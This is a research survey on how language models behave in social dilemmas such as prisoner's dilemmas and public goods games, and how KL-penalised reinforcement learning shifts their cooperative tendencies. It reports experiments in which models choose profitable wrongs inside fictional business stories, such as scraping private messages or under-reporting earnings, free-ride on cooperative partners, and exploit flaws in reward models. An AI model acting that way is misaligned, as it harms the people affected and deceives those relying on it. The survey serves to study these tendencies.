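# Language Models and Reinforcement Learning in Moral and Social Dilemmas

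## What is a social dilemma, and how can a language model and reinforcement learning be combined to act in one?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party does better by not cooperating, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates than if everyone does. Examples include countries that would each rather let the others cut emissions, and fishing fleets that share a stock. Researchers have studied such situations through small games with fixed payoffs since at least Rapoport and Chammah's work in 1965, and since the 1990s they have also trained computer programs to play these games.

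Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned higher rewards. In a social dilemma, refusing to cooperate, or defecting, usually earns the higher reward. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) cites experiments from 1996 onwards in which ordinary reinforcement learners settled into permanent mutual defection. A language model learns to predict how a passage of text is likely to continue, and its training text is full of people sharing, cheating and judging each other. It therefore has tendencies, and something like moral opinions, before it receives any reward. Combining the two methods raises the practical question of how much of those tendencies remains after reinforcement learning, and the harder question of whether the model's opinions are good enough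 to guide a learning agent.

### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) uses a version in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 0. Defecting is what game theorists call a dominant strategy, because it earns a player more whatever the other does: 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both players follow this reasoning, each gets 1 point when they could have had 3.

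When the game is repeated, cooperation can earn more than defection. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Against it, a player who always cooperates earns 15 points over five rounds, while one who always defects earns 8. A self-interested player who plans a few rounds ahead can therefore act the same way as one motivated by goodwill. This cooperation can still break down in the last round, because a player who cooperates four times and then defects earns 16.

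A public goods game extends the problem to a group. Players pay into a pot, the pot is multiplied by some factor, and everyone receives an equal share, whether or not they paid. Free-riding means taking a share without contributing. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the game with ten players and a factor of 3, so each token paid in returned 0.3 tokens to the player who paid it. The game is a social dilemma when the factor is greater than 1, so that the group gains from contributions, but less than the number of players, so that each player gets back less than they contribute.

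In a smaller case, four players have 10 tokens each, the pot is multiplied by 1.6, and each player contributes everything or nothing. If all contribute, the pot of 40 becomes 64 and each player ends with 16. If none contributes, each keeps 10. If only one player free-rides, the pot of 30 becomes 48 and each player receives 12, so the three contributors end with 12 and the free-rider, who kept 10, ends with 22.

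| Other players who contribute | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for keeping the tokens | Cost of contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| 3 | 16 | 22 | 6 |

A contributor loses the same amount in every row because 10 tokens in the pot become 16, of which only 4 come back to the contributor. The other 12 go to the rest of the group. The contributor therefore loses 6 tokens, and the group as a whole gains 6.

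In a common-pool resource game, players take from a shared stock instead of contributing to a shared pot. What one player harvests is no longer available to the others, and if the players harvest too much, the stock recovers slowly or not at all. Duque and colleagues trained agents on one such game, Commons Harvest from the Melting Pot collection of multi-agent tests, where overharvesting brings early gains but later hurts everyone. Doing nothing is free-riding in a public goods game, but it looks like restraint in a common-pool game, so someone reading the results could mistake an agent that never learned to harvest for a restrained one.

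### Social dilemmas and moral dilemmas

In philosophy, a moral dilemma is a conflict of duties. A doctor may promise a patient confidentiality and then learn that the patient is a danger to somebody else. Keeping either duty means breaking the other, even if the doctor isn't tempted to do wrong. In the four-player game, there is little doubt about which joint outcome is best for the four players, but each of them gains by departing from it. The literature often blurs this distinction. Tennant and colleagues, for example, describe everyday situations that resemble a prisoner's dilemma as moral dilemmas. The two kinds of dilemma can also coincide, as when a player has promised a friend to keep the tokens back.

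A designer can build a training reward for a social dilemma from its payoffs, for example by using the players' total. But someone has to decide which duty should give way in the doctor's problem before one answer can be rewarded.

### How reinforcement learning changes a policy

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in a given state, usually by giving each action a probability. The reward is the number that reinforcement learning is designed to maximize. In the four-player game, the state might be what the other players did last round, the policy a probability of contributing, and the reward the player's tokens.

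Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The agent samples actions, and the algorithm computes each action's advantage, which is its reward minus the expected reward in that state. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable, and those with a negative advantage become less probable. Suppose two of the other three players contribute, and the agent contributes nine times in ten. Contributing earns it 12 and keeping its tokens earns it 18, so its average payoff is 12.6. Contributing then has an advantage of −0.6 and keeping the tokens has an advantage of +5.4, so whichever action the agent samples, the update makes it more likely to keep its tokens.

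Two algorithms of this family recur in work on language models. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which limits each update. Once an action's probability has moved beyond a set ratio, 20 per cent in the paper's best setting, moving it further brings no more gain. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it. PPO needs a second network to estimate the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which does not need that network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in that work), uses their mean reward as the baseline, and divides by the standard deviation of their rewards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*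 (2025) explains that omitting the second network saves the memory that another copy of the model would occupy.

### The prior, and the price of leaving it

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt. To make it a player, researchers describe the game in the prompt, name the permitted answers, and treat the model's answer as its move. The model's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to the actions before the training being studied. Because priors depend on wording, Tennant and colleagues called the moves "action1" and "action2" and left out the words "cooperate" and "prisoner's dilemma". They did not want Gemma2-2b-it, the small model they trained, to reproduce memorized text about a famous game. Swapping the two labels slightly altered the model's early behaviour, but not the overall course of training.

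Training for reward alone would do nothing to preserve this prior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best policy under reward alone puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, even when the reward perfectly measures what people want. In practice the text becomes repetitive and less fluent. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, list other problems: the language drifts, the model exploits flaws in the reward, and it forgets skills it had.

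The usual remedy is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the trained policy away from a reference policy, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. That divergence is the average, over the actions the new policy takes, of the logarithm of new probability divided by reference probability. It is zero when the two policies agree. Training then aims at the expected reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the price. The reference is usually the model as it stood before this training. (Schulman and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, but against the policy of the previous update. Theirs limits the speed of change and leaves the destination open.)

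### How much of a prior survives

The penalised objective has an exact best solution, which Korbak and colleagues state as follows:

new probability = prior probability × exp(reward / β) ÷ Z

Here exp is the exponential function and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove the formula, we write out the divergence and collect the logarithms, which turns the objective into a constant minus β times the divergence between the new policy and the formula's right-hand side. A divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the new policy equals the right-hand side, which makes the divergence zero. Physicists call this form the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory into reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayesian updating, with the reward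 as evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the algebra is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from a check of correctness. The reward can also be a game's payoff.

A model that contributes with probability 0.9 in the four-player game has prior odds of 9 to 1 on contributing. If its reward is its own tokens, contributing earns it 6 fewer than not contributing, whatever the others do. Only this difference matters, because a constant added to both rewards cancels in Z. Training therefore multiplies the odds on contributing by exp(−6/β).

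| β | Factor on the odds | Odds on contributing after training | Probability of contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 4.9 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.135 | 1.2 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.022 | 0.02 |

At β = 3, the optimal policy is close to a coin toss because it has the smallest total loss relative to a player who keeps everything and incurs no penalty. Staying at 0.9 gives up 5.4 tokens on average and incurs no penalty. Always keeping the tokens gives up none, but the penalty for moving that far is 3 times the logarithm of 10, about 6.9. The mixture at 0.55 gives up 3.3 tokens on average and incurs a penalty of 1.2, for a total loss of 4.5.

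Prior odds of 9 to 1 are worth β × ln 9 tokens, which is 6.6 tokens at β = 3 and 2.2 at β = 1. Contributing remains the more likely choice only while that amount exceeds the 6 tokens lost by contributing, which requires β above roughly 2.7. Whether a cooperative habit survives therefore depends on the strength of the habit, the tokens lost by acting on it, and the penalty for changing it. Even a prior probability of 0.99 drops to about 0.20 at β = 1. Because β is in the same units as the reward, a reported value of β is hard to interpret without the scale of the payoffs.

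Some training schemes, including an iterative version in *DeepSeekMath*, weaken the protection further by periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), k rounds of this have the same end point, in an idealised analysis, as one round with β divided by k. Three rounds at β = 3 thus lower the probability of contributing from 0.9 to 0.55, then 0.14, then 0.02, the same end point as one round at β = 1. In that paper's experiments, however, the two methods reached similar scores on the learned reward, but resetting the reference policy did better on the true reward.

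The multiplication also affects rare actions. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every action that starts with some probability keeps some, while *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that an action with a prior of exactly zero can never appear. Language models seldom assign exactly zero, but *SAGE* (2026) argues that outputs the reference policy rarely samples stay effectively out of reach, because the model learns from the outputs it samples. If a model contributes once in a thousand games, a batch of 64 samples has only about a 6 per cent chance of including a contribution. Even a large reward for contributing would therefore have no effect in most batches.

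This describes an ideal end point, which real training misses in ways that partly depend on the algorithm. GRPO is the clearest case because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, which removes the size of the sacrifice. In a group with nine contributions and one refusal, each contribution gets an advantage of about −0.33 and the refusal about +3, whether contributing costs 6 tokens or 0.06. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that GRPO's stable policies do not follow the exponential formula, and suggest that at a common default of β = 0.04 the outcome may mostly reflect the reward. Shah and colleagues add that GRPO's way of including the penalty gives a biased gradient, so the algorithm does not optimise the intended objective, although it trained stably in their tests on mathematics. Tennant and colleagues used PPO with an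 automatic controller that varied β during training, so no single value describes their runs. Repeated play can also change the calculation, because if the other players answer a refusal by withholding their own tokens next round, the long-run cost of contributing is no longer 6. The worked numbers are best taken as a guide to the direction of each effect and its approximate strength.

### Where the language model can sit

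The most direct approach is to train the language model itself as the agent. Its answer is its move, and the reward updates its weights. The model supplies the prior in the formula, and the last few paragraphs apply to it. Tennant and colleagues trained their model this way for 1,000 episodes. In some runs the reward was the game's points. In others it was a moral reward, which is given for meeting a moral standard and can supplement or replace the game's payoff.

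A language model can also be the source of reward for another agent, which may then be a small network that cannot process language. The language model scores each of the agent's actions, and the score either serves as the whole reward or is added to the task reward to steer what the agent learns (reward shaping). A language model used this way is called a model judge. Its weights stay fixed, so the game's payoffs cannot change its prior. Its mistakes are amplified, however, because they enter the formula inside the exponential. At β = 1, overrating an action by 3 points multiplies the odds on that action by about 20. Korbak and colleagues warn that a policy trained against any reward model can find and exploit inputs that fool it. The judge's score must also be large enough to outweigh the game's payoffs. In the four-player game, contributing becomes the better-paid choice only when the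 penalty for free-riding exceeds 6 tokens.

The language model can also write the other agent's policy or advise it directly, without using a reward. It might write a program that plays the game, a design that Tennant and colleagues mention for video games but set aside as more specialised. People can inspect such a program before it runs. Alternatively, the model might answer a question just before each move, leaving the agent to weigh the advice. This advice can respond to circumstances the programmer did not foresee, but the agent needs some rule for when to follow it.

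### What agents do and what they ought to do

We can count how often an agent contributes, but we can't reliably infer its reasons from the count. Hu and colleagues placed language-model agents in groups with programmed players that always gave everything, and contributions held up better in those groups. When the agents were then moved to a single round with strangers, most went back to acting in their own interest. The researchers concluded that the agents had complied with their surroundings without adopting a norm of sharing. One round is a weak test of that conclusion, but it does distinguish cooperative behaviour from a lasting disposition to cooperate.

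Whether an agent ought to contribute is a separate question that counting cannot settle. Cooperation among players can harm everyone else. For example, sellers who agree to keep prices high have solved their prisoner's dilemma at their customers' expense. Even within the game, people who agree on every payoff in the table can disagree about what a player should do. If the other three players all free-ride, a contribution from the fourth still makes the group 6 tokens richer, so a person who judges by total welfare would recommend it. Someone who thinks fairness means returning like for like would allow the fourth player to keep the tokens.

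A language model can often use the same words to predict what most people would say and to give normative guidance, which is advice, scores or rules about what an agent ought to do. For example, "A decent player would contribute here" could be either. A survey can check the prediction, but checking the guidance also requires a reason to think the majority is right. Using the model's answer as a reward in training assumes that such a reason exists.

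## How do language models choose in social dilemmas before they are trained on them?

The model's prior determines what penalised training can preserve or strengthen. Several research groups have measured such priors by having language models play social dilemmas without further training. Almost all of these models had already undergone instruction tuning, in which a developer trains a model to follow requests helpfully. Habits that seem to come from pretraining text may therefore come partly from instruction tuning.

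### When the better payoff requires a wrongful act

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoralSim, a test that sets the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game in short business stories where the move with the better payoff is also morally wrong. The model plays John, and the other player is Kate. In the contract story, they are business partners who have signed an agreement to report their earnings truthfully and pool them, and either can under-report. In the privacy story, they run rival AI companies, and in the prisoner's dilemma version either can train its system on scraped emails and private chats. In the green production story, they sell a household cleaner advertised as environmentally safe, and either can switch to a cheaper, harmful formula. Each game also has a neutral version without the moral content.

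The privacy story illustrates the prisoner's dilemma payoffs. If 88 new users arrive in a month and both companies respect privacy, each gets 44. A lone violator gets 66 and leaves its rival 22. If both violate, the scandal shrinks the market to 60, and each gets 30. Violating therefore earns a company more that month whatever its rival does. A lone violation leaves the companies' joint profit at 88, but it hurts the rival and the people whose messages the company took, who have no payoff in the game.

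The public goods prompts describe a pool that the two players split equally, but nothing multiplies it. A player who pays in 93 gets 46.5 back and the other player gets 46.5, so the pair gains no money. Backmann and colleagues themselves call this case degenerate when they define the game, because neither the individual nor the group has a financial reason to contribute. Any reason a model has for contributing must therefore come from the story in the prompt.

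Each model faced a scripted partner who always cooperated or always defected. Half of the configurations added a survival condition, under which John went bankrupt and the game ended if his payoff fell below 20 in any month. Two games, four stories (counting the neutral one), two partners and two survival settings make 32 configurations, and the researchers ran each five times. They gave the models no explicit goal. The morality score is the share of rounds in which the model cooperated or, in the public goods game, the average share of the full amount that it paid. The nine model versions date from mid-2024 to spring 2025.

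| Model | Morality score, neutral version (%) | Morality score, moral stories (%) | Payoff in moral stories (0 = worst available, 100 = best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8 | 76.3 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 68.1 | 32.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 | 55.8 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 48.7 | 49.3 |
| o3-mini | 20.1 | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8 | 30.1 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6 | 22.7 | 76.1 |
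| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7 | 15.3 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0 | 7.9 | 91.5 |

Every model cooperated more when the story gave it a moral reason to, but none cooperated reliably. More capable models did not act better. GPT-4o-mini scored above the larger GPT-4o, and the two lowest-scoring models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models also free-ride in other experiments, but o3-mini, another reasoning model, scored in the middle here. The comparison covers only nine models from six developers, so it can't separate the effect of capability from that of each developer's training.

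A high score isn't clear evidence that a model is acting on principle either. In the neutral prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o-mini cooperated in about half of the rounds with a partner that never cooperated. It had no promise to keep and nobody outside the game to protect, so it may just have played badly.

### What moved the choices

To rank the experimental settings by influence, Backmann and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each morality score from them, then measured how much its errors grew when they scrambled one setting. The type of game accounted for between 24 and 62 per cent of the total importance, depending on the language model. The contract was the most influential of the three stories for every model. The partner's behaviour mattered most for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 37 per cent. The settings explained 87 per cent of the variation in DeepSeek-R1's scores but only 26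 per cent for Llama 3.3.

These effects can be large in single configurations. With an honest partner and no threat of bankruptcy, DeepSeek-R1 reported all of its earnings throughout the public goods version of the contract story but never reported them in the prisoner's dilemma version. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the prisoner's dilemma prompt may make the dishonest option look legitimate because it has to list that option and its consequences. The bankruptcy rule could have a similar effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet respected users' privacy in every round of the prisoner's dilemma with a cooperating rival, but in fewer than 2 per cent of rounds once it could go bankrupt.

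Most models behaved best in the contract story and worst in the privacy story, even though breaking the contract harms only Kate and the wrongs in the other two stories harm outsiders. The researchers think the order may be due to Kate being a partner in the contract story and a competitor in the others. The contract prompt also states John's duty outright, which could have improved the models' behavior in that story.

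GPT-4o respected privacy in 40 per cent of rounds with a cooperating rival, with a standard deviation of 54.8 points over five runs. Those figures are only possible if it respected privacy in every round of two runs and no rounds of the other three. In each run, the agent settled into one course of action early and kept to it, perhaps because its prompt included a memory of the last three rounds.

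When the researchers paraphrased the prompts for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the morality scores changed by only 1.8 points on average. This is limited evidence that wording doesn't matter, because in three of the four configurations tested (two per model), the original score was already 100 or close to zero, which left little or no room for it to move in one direction.

### Do the stakes matter?

A model that weighs costs and benefits should contribute more when it loses less by contributing. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, in groups of three copies of the same model. In each of ten rounds, each player put 10 tokens or nothing into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and split it equally among the players. A contributor got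 back a third of its own multiplied 10 tokens, so it lost about 6.3, 3.3 or 0.3 tokens by contributing.

Contribution rates started at around 40 to 60 per cent, were mostly higher with larger factors, and declined towards the end. They fell faster when the prompts were in Vietnamese than when they were in English. Some agents were also given a personality, and instructions to be selfish reduced cooperation to about 2 per cent for Claude, 1 per cent for Mistral and zero for GPT-4o. Each curve averages only six to ten runs, too few to support fine comparisons between models. The same researchers also multiplied all the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma by 0.1 or 10, but they describe the numbers as payoffs in one place and penalties in another. The results are hard to use because which option counts as cooperation depends on which description is correct.

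*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, reports a larger test on newer models. It uses a collective-risk game, in which players contribute to a pool to prevent a disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, they all lose everything with probability p. If everyone contributes an equal share of 20 units, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player can expect 40 × (1 − p), which is 36 units at a 10 per cent risk and 4 at a 90 per cent risk. Players therefore do better by sharing the contributions equally than by all contributing nothing only when the risk is above one half. Unlike in an ordinary public goods game, contributing can also be in a player's own interest. If the other five have contributed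 100 units in total and the risk is 90 per cent, a player does better to contribute the missing 20.

The study tested five models, each from a different developer: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The researchers picked the kind of models that companies might deploy in large numbers. Qwen3-235B dates from 2025, but the panel as a whole is the most recent in these experiments. MoralSim tested Qwen3-235B as a reasoning model, whereas this study used a build without a reasoning mode.

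In groups of identical copies, every model except Grok paid close to 20 at every positive risk of disaster, from low to certain. Human groups in the original version of this game reached the target in half of their games at 90 per cent risk and in none at 10 per cent. A player who dreads losing everything might reasonably pay even at 10 per cent, but four of the five models also paid at zero risk, when a payment protects nobody.

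Huynh and colleagues then replaced the prompt's moral wording, such as "climate account" and the statement that the group "must" reach the target. This made little difference to most models. Adding a statement that only the player's own final cash mattered had a much larger effect.

| Model | Zero risk, original prompt | Zero risk, own cash as goal | 10% risk, own cash as goal | 90% risk, own cash as goal |
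|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

*Average units paid per player, out of 40.*

The original prompt gave the group a target but gave the player no goal. Most of the models may have adopted the group's target, in which case their payments show how they fill a gap in the instructions. The researchers tried only one wording of the added selfish goal and no goal about the group's payoff, so they can't tell whether the effect came from the goal being selfish or from having any goal. Even with the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying its full share at high risk.

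The models answered questions about the game better than they played it. When asked in separate calls which plan would earn more on average, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly. Their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions stayed almost the same. So a model's correct answer about which action is best is weak evidence that it will take that action.

### How far ahead do the models reason?

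One explanation for such steady contributions is that the models reason only a step or two about the other players. Economists describe this with level-k reasoning, which they usually illustrate with a guessing game where everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and guesses 50 on average. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 and picks two-thirds of 50, about 33. A level-2 player assumes the others are at level 1 and picks 22. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0. In the first experiments, people guessed about 37 on average, which suggests one or two steps.

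In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) gave this guessing game and a public goods game to Qwen 2.5, a 2024 model family, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Teo calls a player static if it keeps the same level throughout a repeated game, and dynamic if it revises its level after seeing what the others do. In the public goods game, four players each had 20 tokens per round, and each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every player. The models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size, whereas human players in the comparison data cut theirs by 0.91 tokens per round.

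Teo also told the models what the others had contributed on average and asked for a response. The 32-billion-parameter model raised its own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token from the others, which is close to the human range, while the 1.5-billion model changed its contribution by at most 0.23. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end. But when the prompt announced the last round, its contribution stayed the same at all but one sampling temperature, even though cooperating could no longer serve its usual purpose of keeping the others cooperating. Teo concludes that the model retrieves a response that suits the type of game rather than calculating one from the current position.

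The evidence for retrieval is stronger than the evidence for levels of reasoning. In the guessing game, larger models mostly guessed lower, as deeper reasoning would predict, but the largest model's guess rose back to 44.4. In the public goods game, a player who wants tokens should contribute nothing whatever the others do, so every level from 1 upwards makes the same prediction. Matching other people's contributions is a sign of reciprocity, but it is weak evidence about depth of reasoning. Flat contributions are also weaker evidence in groups of near-identical agents, because no agent starts a decline that the others might react to. The study is a working draft and covers only one model family.

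Some newer models do defect at the end. Teo cites Affonso's benchmark of 25 models, in which cooperation collapses in the final round of games with a known length. In the collective-risk game, copies of Qwen3-235B contributed 2 units round after round and then almost always nothing in the tenth, and their groups reached the target in only 2 per cent of games. Huynh and colleagues found that Qwen withheld the last contribution as often when the group needed it as when it did not. The model seems to have reacted only to the round number, which could be as much a retrieved habit as Qwen 2.5's steady giving.

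### Other players and the record of past rounds

The other players' behaviour affected contributions much more than the risk did. When Huynh and colleagues placed one model among five scripted players who always paid the same amount, the partners' type explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in what four of the models paid. The risk level, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5 per cent. The responses were still far from self-interested calculation. The models played optimally in 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 the best plan was to pay the equal share. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept paying after the outcome was certain, though some of this may be due to arithmetic errors, since the prompt didn't show the running total.

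Hu and colleagues ran 108 sessions with groups of ten players, of which none, one or two were "anchoring agents" programmed to always contribute everything. The other players were GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. In public sessions the models saw each player's contribution, and in anonymous sessions they saw only the average. Half of the sessions had an announced end after ten rounds. Without anchoring agents, contributions started at about 55 per cent of a player's wealth and fell by about 3 percentage points per round. One anchoring agent almost stopped the fall, and two turned it into a slight rise. Making contributions public had about the same effect as adding one anchoring agent.

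The agents also predicted what the others would give. With two anchoring agents present, which always give 100 per cent, they underestimated the others by a further 5 points and gave about 4 points less relative to their own predictions. Hu and colleagues interpret the second result as free-riding on players who were sure to give. The larger underestimate may be partly arithmetic, because the anchoring agents raise the true average at once, and an agent that doesn't change its forecast will then underestimate by more.

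The agents then played a single round with strangers. Which model an agent used predicted how much it gave better than anything it had experienced earlier. DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4 of its 10 tokens, Gemini gave much more, and GPT-4.1 gave very little. GPT-4.1 was more generous only after public sessions with two anchoring agents. The researchers suggest that it was seeking approval, but each condition had only three sessions, so this exception could be due to chance.

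An agent learns about the other players from the record of past rounds in its prompt. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many of these rounds the agent could see, from none to 80. They tested seven models with downloadable weights, none newer than 2025, including Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral-7B and two sizes of GPT-OSS. The models played four games for up to 500 rounds: a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which players can gain by undercutting each other's claims. In the prompt, the researchers asked the models to maximise their long-term reward and told them that another round would very probably follow.

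The agents mostly defected when they could see no record of earlier rounds. Cooperation was usually highest when they could see between one and five rounds, and it fell as the record grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. For example, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92 per cent of prisoner's dilemma rounds with a two-round record and in 21 per cent with an 80-round record. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or above however long the record was.

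With a longer record, each defection and any retaliation that followed stay in the prompt for longer. Liu and colleagues tested whether the prompt's content or its length caused the decline in cooperation by replacing the real history with an invented cooperative one of the same length, and much of the cooperation returned. The agents may have been retaliating for past defections or continuing the pattern in the prompt, as a text predictor would, and these results fit both explanations. Telling the models not to reason in writing also often reduced the decline.

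The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on written reasoning about long-term benefits, taken from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, this raised cooperation by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games, three of which were not in the training data. They chose the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98 per cent of them also ended in a cooperative move, so the model may have learned to cooperate from those moves, whether or not it also learned to think ahead.

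### Norms that a group makes for itself

The researchers fixed the rules in all of these games, but Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) let the agents propose their own rules in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. The agents share a renewable stock, such as fish in a lake. An agent's catch depends on its effort and on how many fish are left, and the remaining fish then breed. Suppose the lake can hold 100 fish and the growth rate is 0.4. If the agents fish the stock down to 50, it regrows by 10, so ten agents can each take one fish per round indefinitely. If they fish it down to 20, it regrows by only 6.4, and taking 10 per round will soon empty the lake.

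The agents learn from their own catches and the results of a few others, without access to these equations or a table of payoffs. They can punish another agent, but doing so lowers their own payoff. Each round, they also propose rules in ordinary language and vote on which one applies in the next round.

Copying successful peers doesn't necessarily help the group. Huynh and colleagues simulated a population in which agents copy whoever earns more. Within one group of six, the player who contributes least earns the most, so copying favoured Qwen3-235B. At 90 per cent risk, groups selected this way reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent when the model was chosen at random. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, copying at moderate and high risk instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributes exactly its share.

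Punishment can make an agent that overfishes look less successful, which gives other agents less reason to copy it. When Gupta and colleagues tested their design with simple programmed agents, cooperation faded after they turned off punishment in round 15. With language models as agents, they report that punishment and social learning can produce cooperation in groups built from different models, although some models sustain it better than others.

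### A stable disposition or a response to the situation?

Some evidence suggests that models differ in stable ways. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 differed in their generosity to strangers, largely regardless of what had happened to them before. In MoralSim, Qwen3-235B chose the better-paying action almost every time, across stories about quite different wrongs. In the collective-risk game, the build of Qwen3-235B without a reasoning mode contributed close to an equal share even when the risk was zero and contributing could only lose it money. This difference from MoralSim may come from the reasoning or from the game, so it doesn't show that one model changes its behaviour with the situation. DeepSeek-R1 gives firmer evidence against a fixed disposition, because with an honest partner it always kept the contract in one game and always broke it in the other.

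The formula for penalised training lets us compare the effect of the model with the effect of the wording, because under it a difference in starting odds is worth β times the difference in log odds. In MoralSim's moral stories, the most and least cooperative models differ by about 3.6β. Replacing the neutral version with a moral story shifted GPT-4o by about 2.1β. At β = 3, that shift is worth 6.4 tokens, slightly more than the 6 tokens a player loses by contributing in the four-player game described earlier. The comparison is only approximate because these are averages over different games and partners, but the wording evidently matters on the same scale as the choice of model.

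Before this training, a language model's choices in social dilemmas are best understood as a set of tendencies that differ between models and depend on the story, the stated goal, the type of game and the recent moves. To find out what training changed, an experimenter therefore has to test the model beforehand with the same prompts and opponents used afterwards. A cooperation rate taken from another study could be far enough off to hide a real effect of training or suggest a false one.

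### What such games can and cannot show

Because everyone knows the payoffs in these games, researchers can make cleaner comparisons than real workplaces usually allow. They can work out the best reply to a scripted partner, change one condition at a time, and identify actions that make no sense for any player who cares about money, such as paying to prevent a disaster that cannot happen.

But the prompt asks for the decision of John, a fictional chief executive, and the model loses nothing if he goes bankrupt. A language model could choose the profitable violation because it predicts that a character like John would do so. Backmann and colleagues explicitly decline to treat the choices as evidence of moral reasoning or intent. We can't tell from MoralSim whether a model that handles real customer data would behave better or worse than John.

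The models have also been trained on text about these games. The prisoner's dilemma appears in textbooks and many articles, often with advice on how to play it, and Gupta and colleagues warn that games with visible payoffs may bring out memorized strategies. Disguising the game is only a partial remedy. The original collective-risk prompt named the game, and removing both the name and the moral wording barely changed most models' average contributions. The name may not have mattered, or the models may have recognized the game from its rules. Gupta and colleagues hide the payoffs, which makes recall less useful but leaves researchers unable to tell whether an agent that overfished was greedy or had misjudged how fast the fish would breed.

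## What happens to cooperation when training rewards only correct answers or a player's own payoff?

Much of the reinforcement learning done on language models has no moral term in the reward. Developers often reward correct answers to mathematics or programming problems, which is how they produce reasoning models. This reward doesn't depend on cooperation, so any change in cooperation is a side effect. Researchers have also trained language models on games where the reward is the player's own points, which affects cooperation directly.

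### Reasoning models in a public goods game

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares reasoning models with ordinary ones in a public goods game adapted from a 2006 experiment with people by Gürerk and colleagues. Seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first joins either a sanctioning institution or a sanction-free one. It then receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into its institution's pot, which is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among that institution's members. Only members of the sanctioning institution can then spend up to 20 further tokens on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment takes three from the target.

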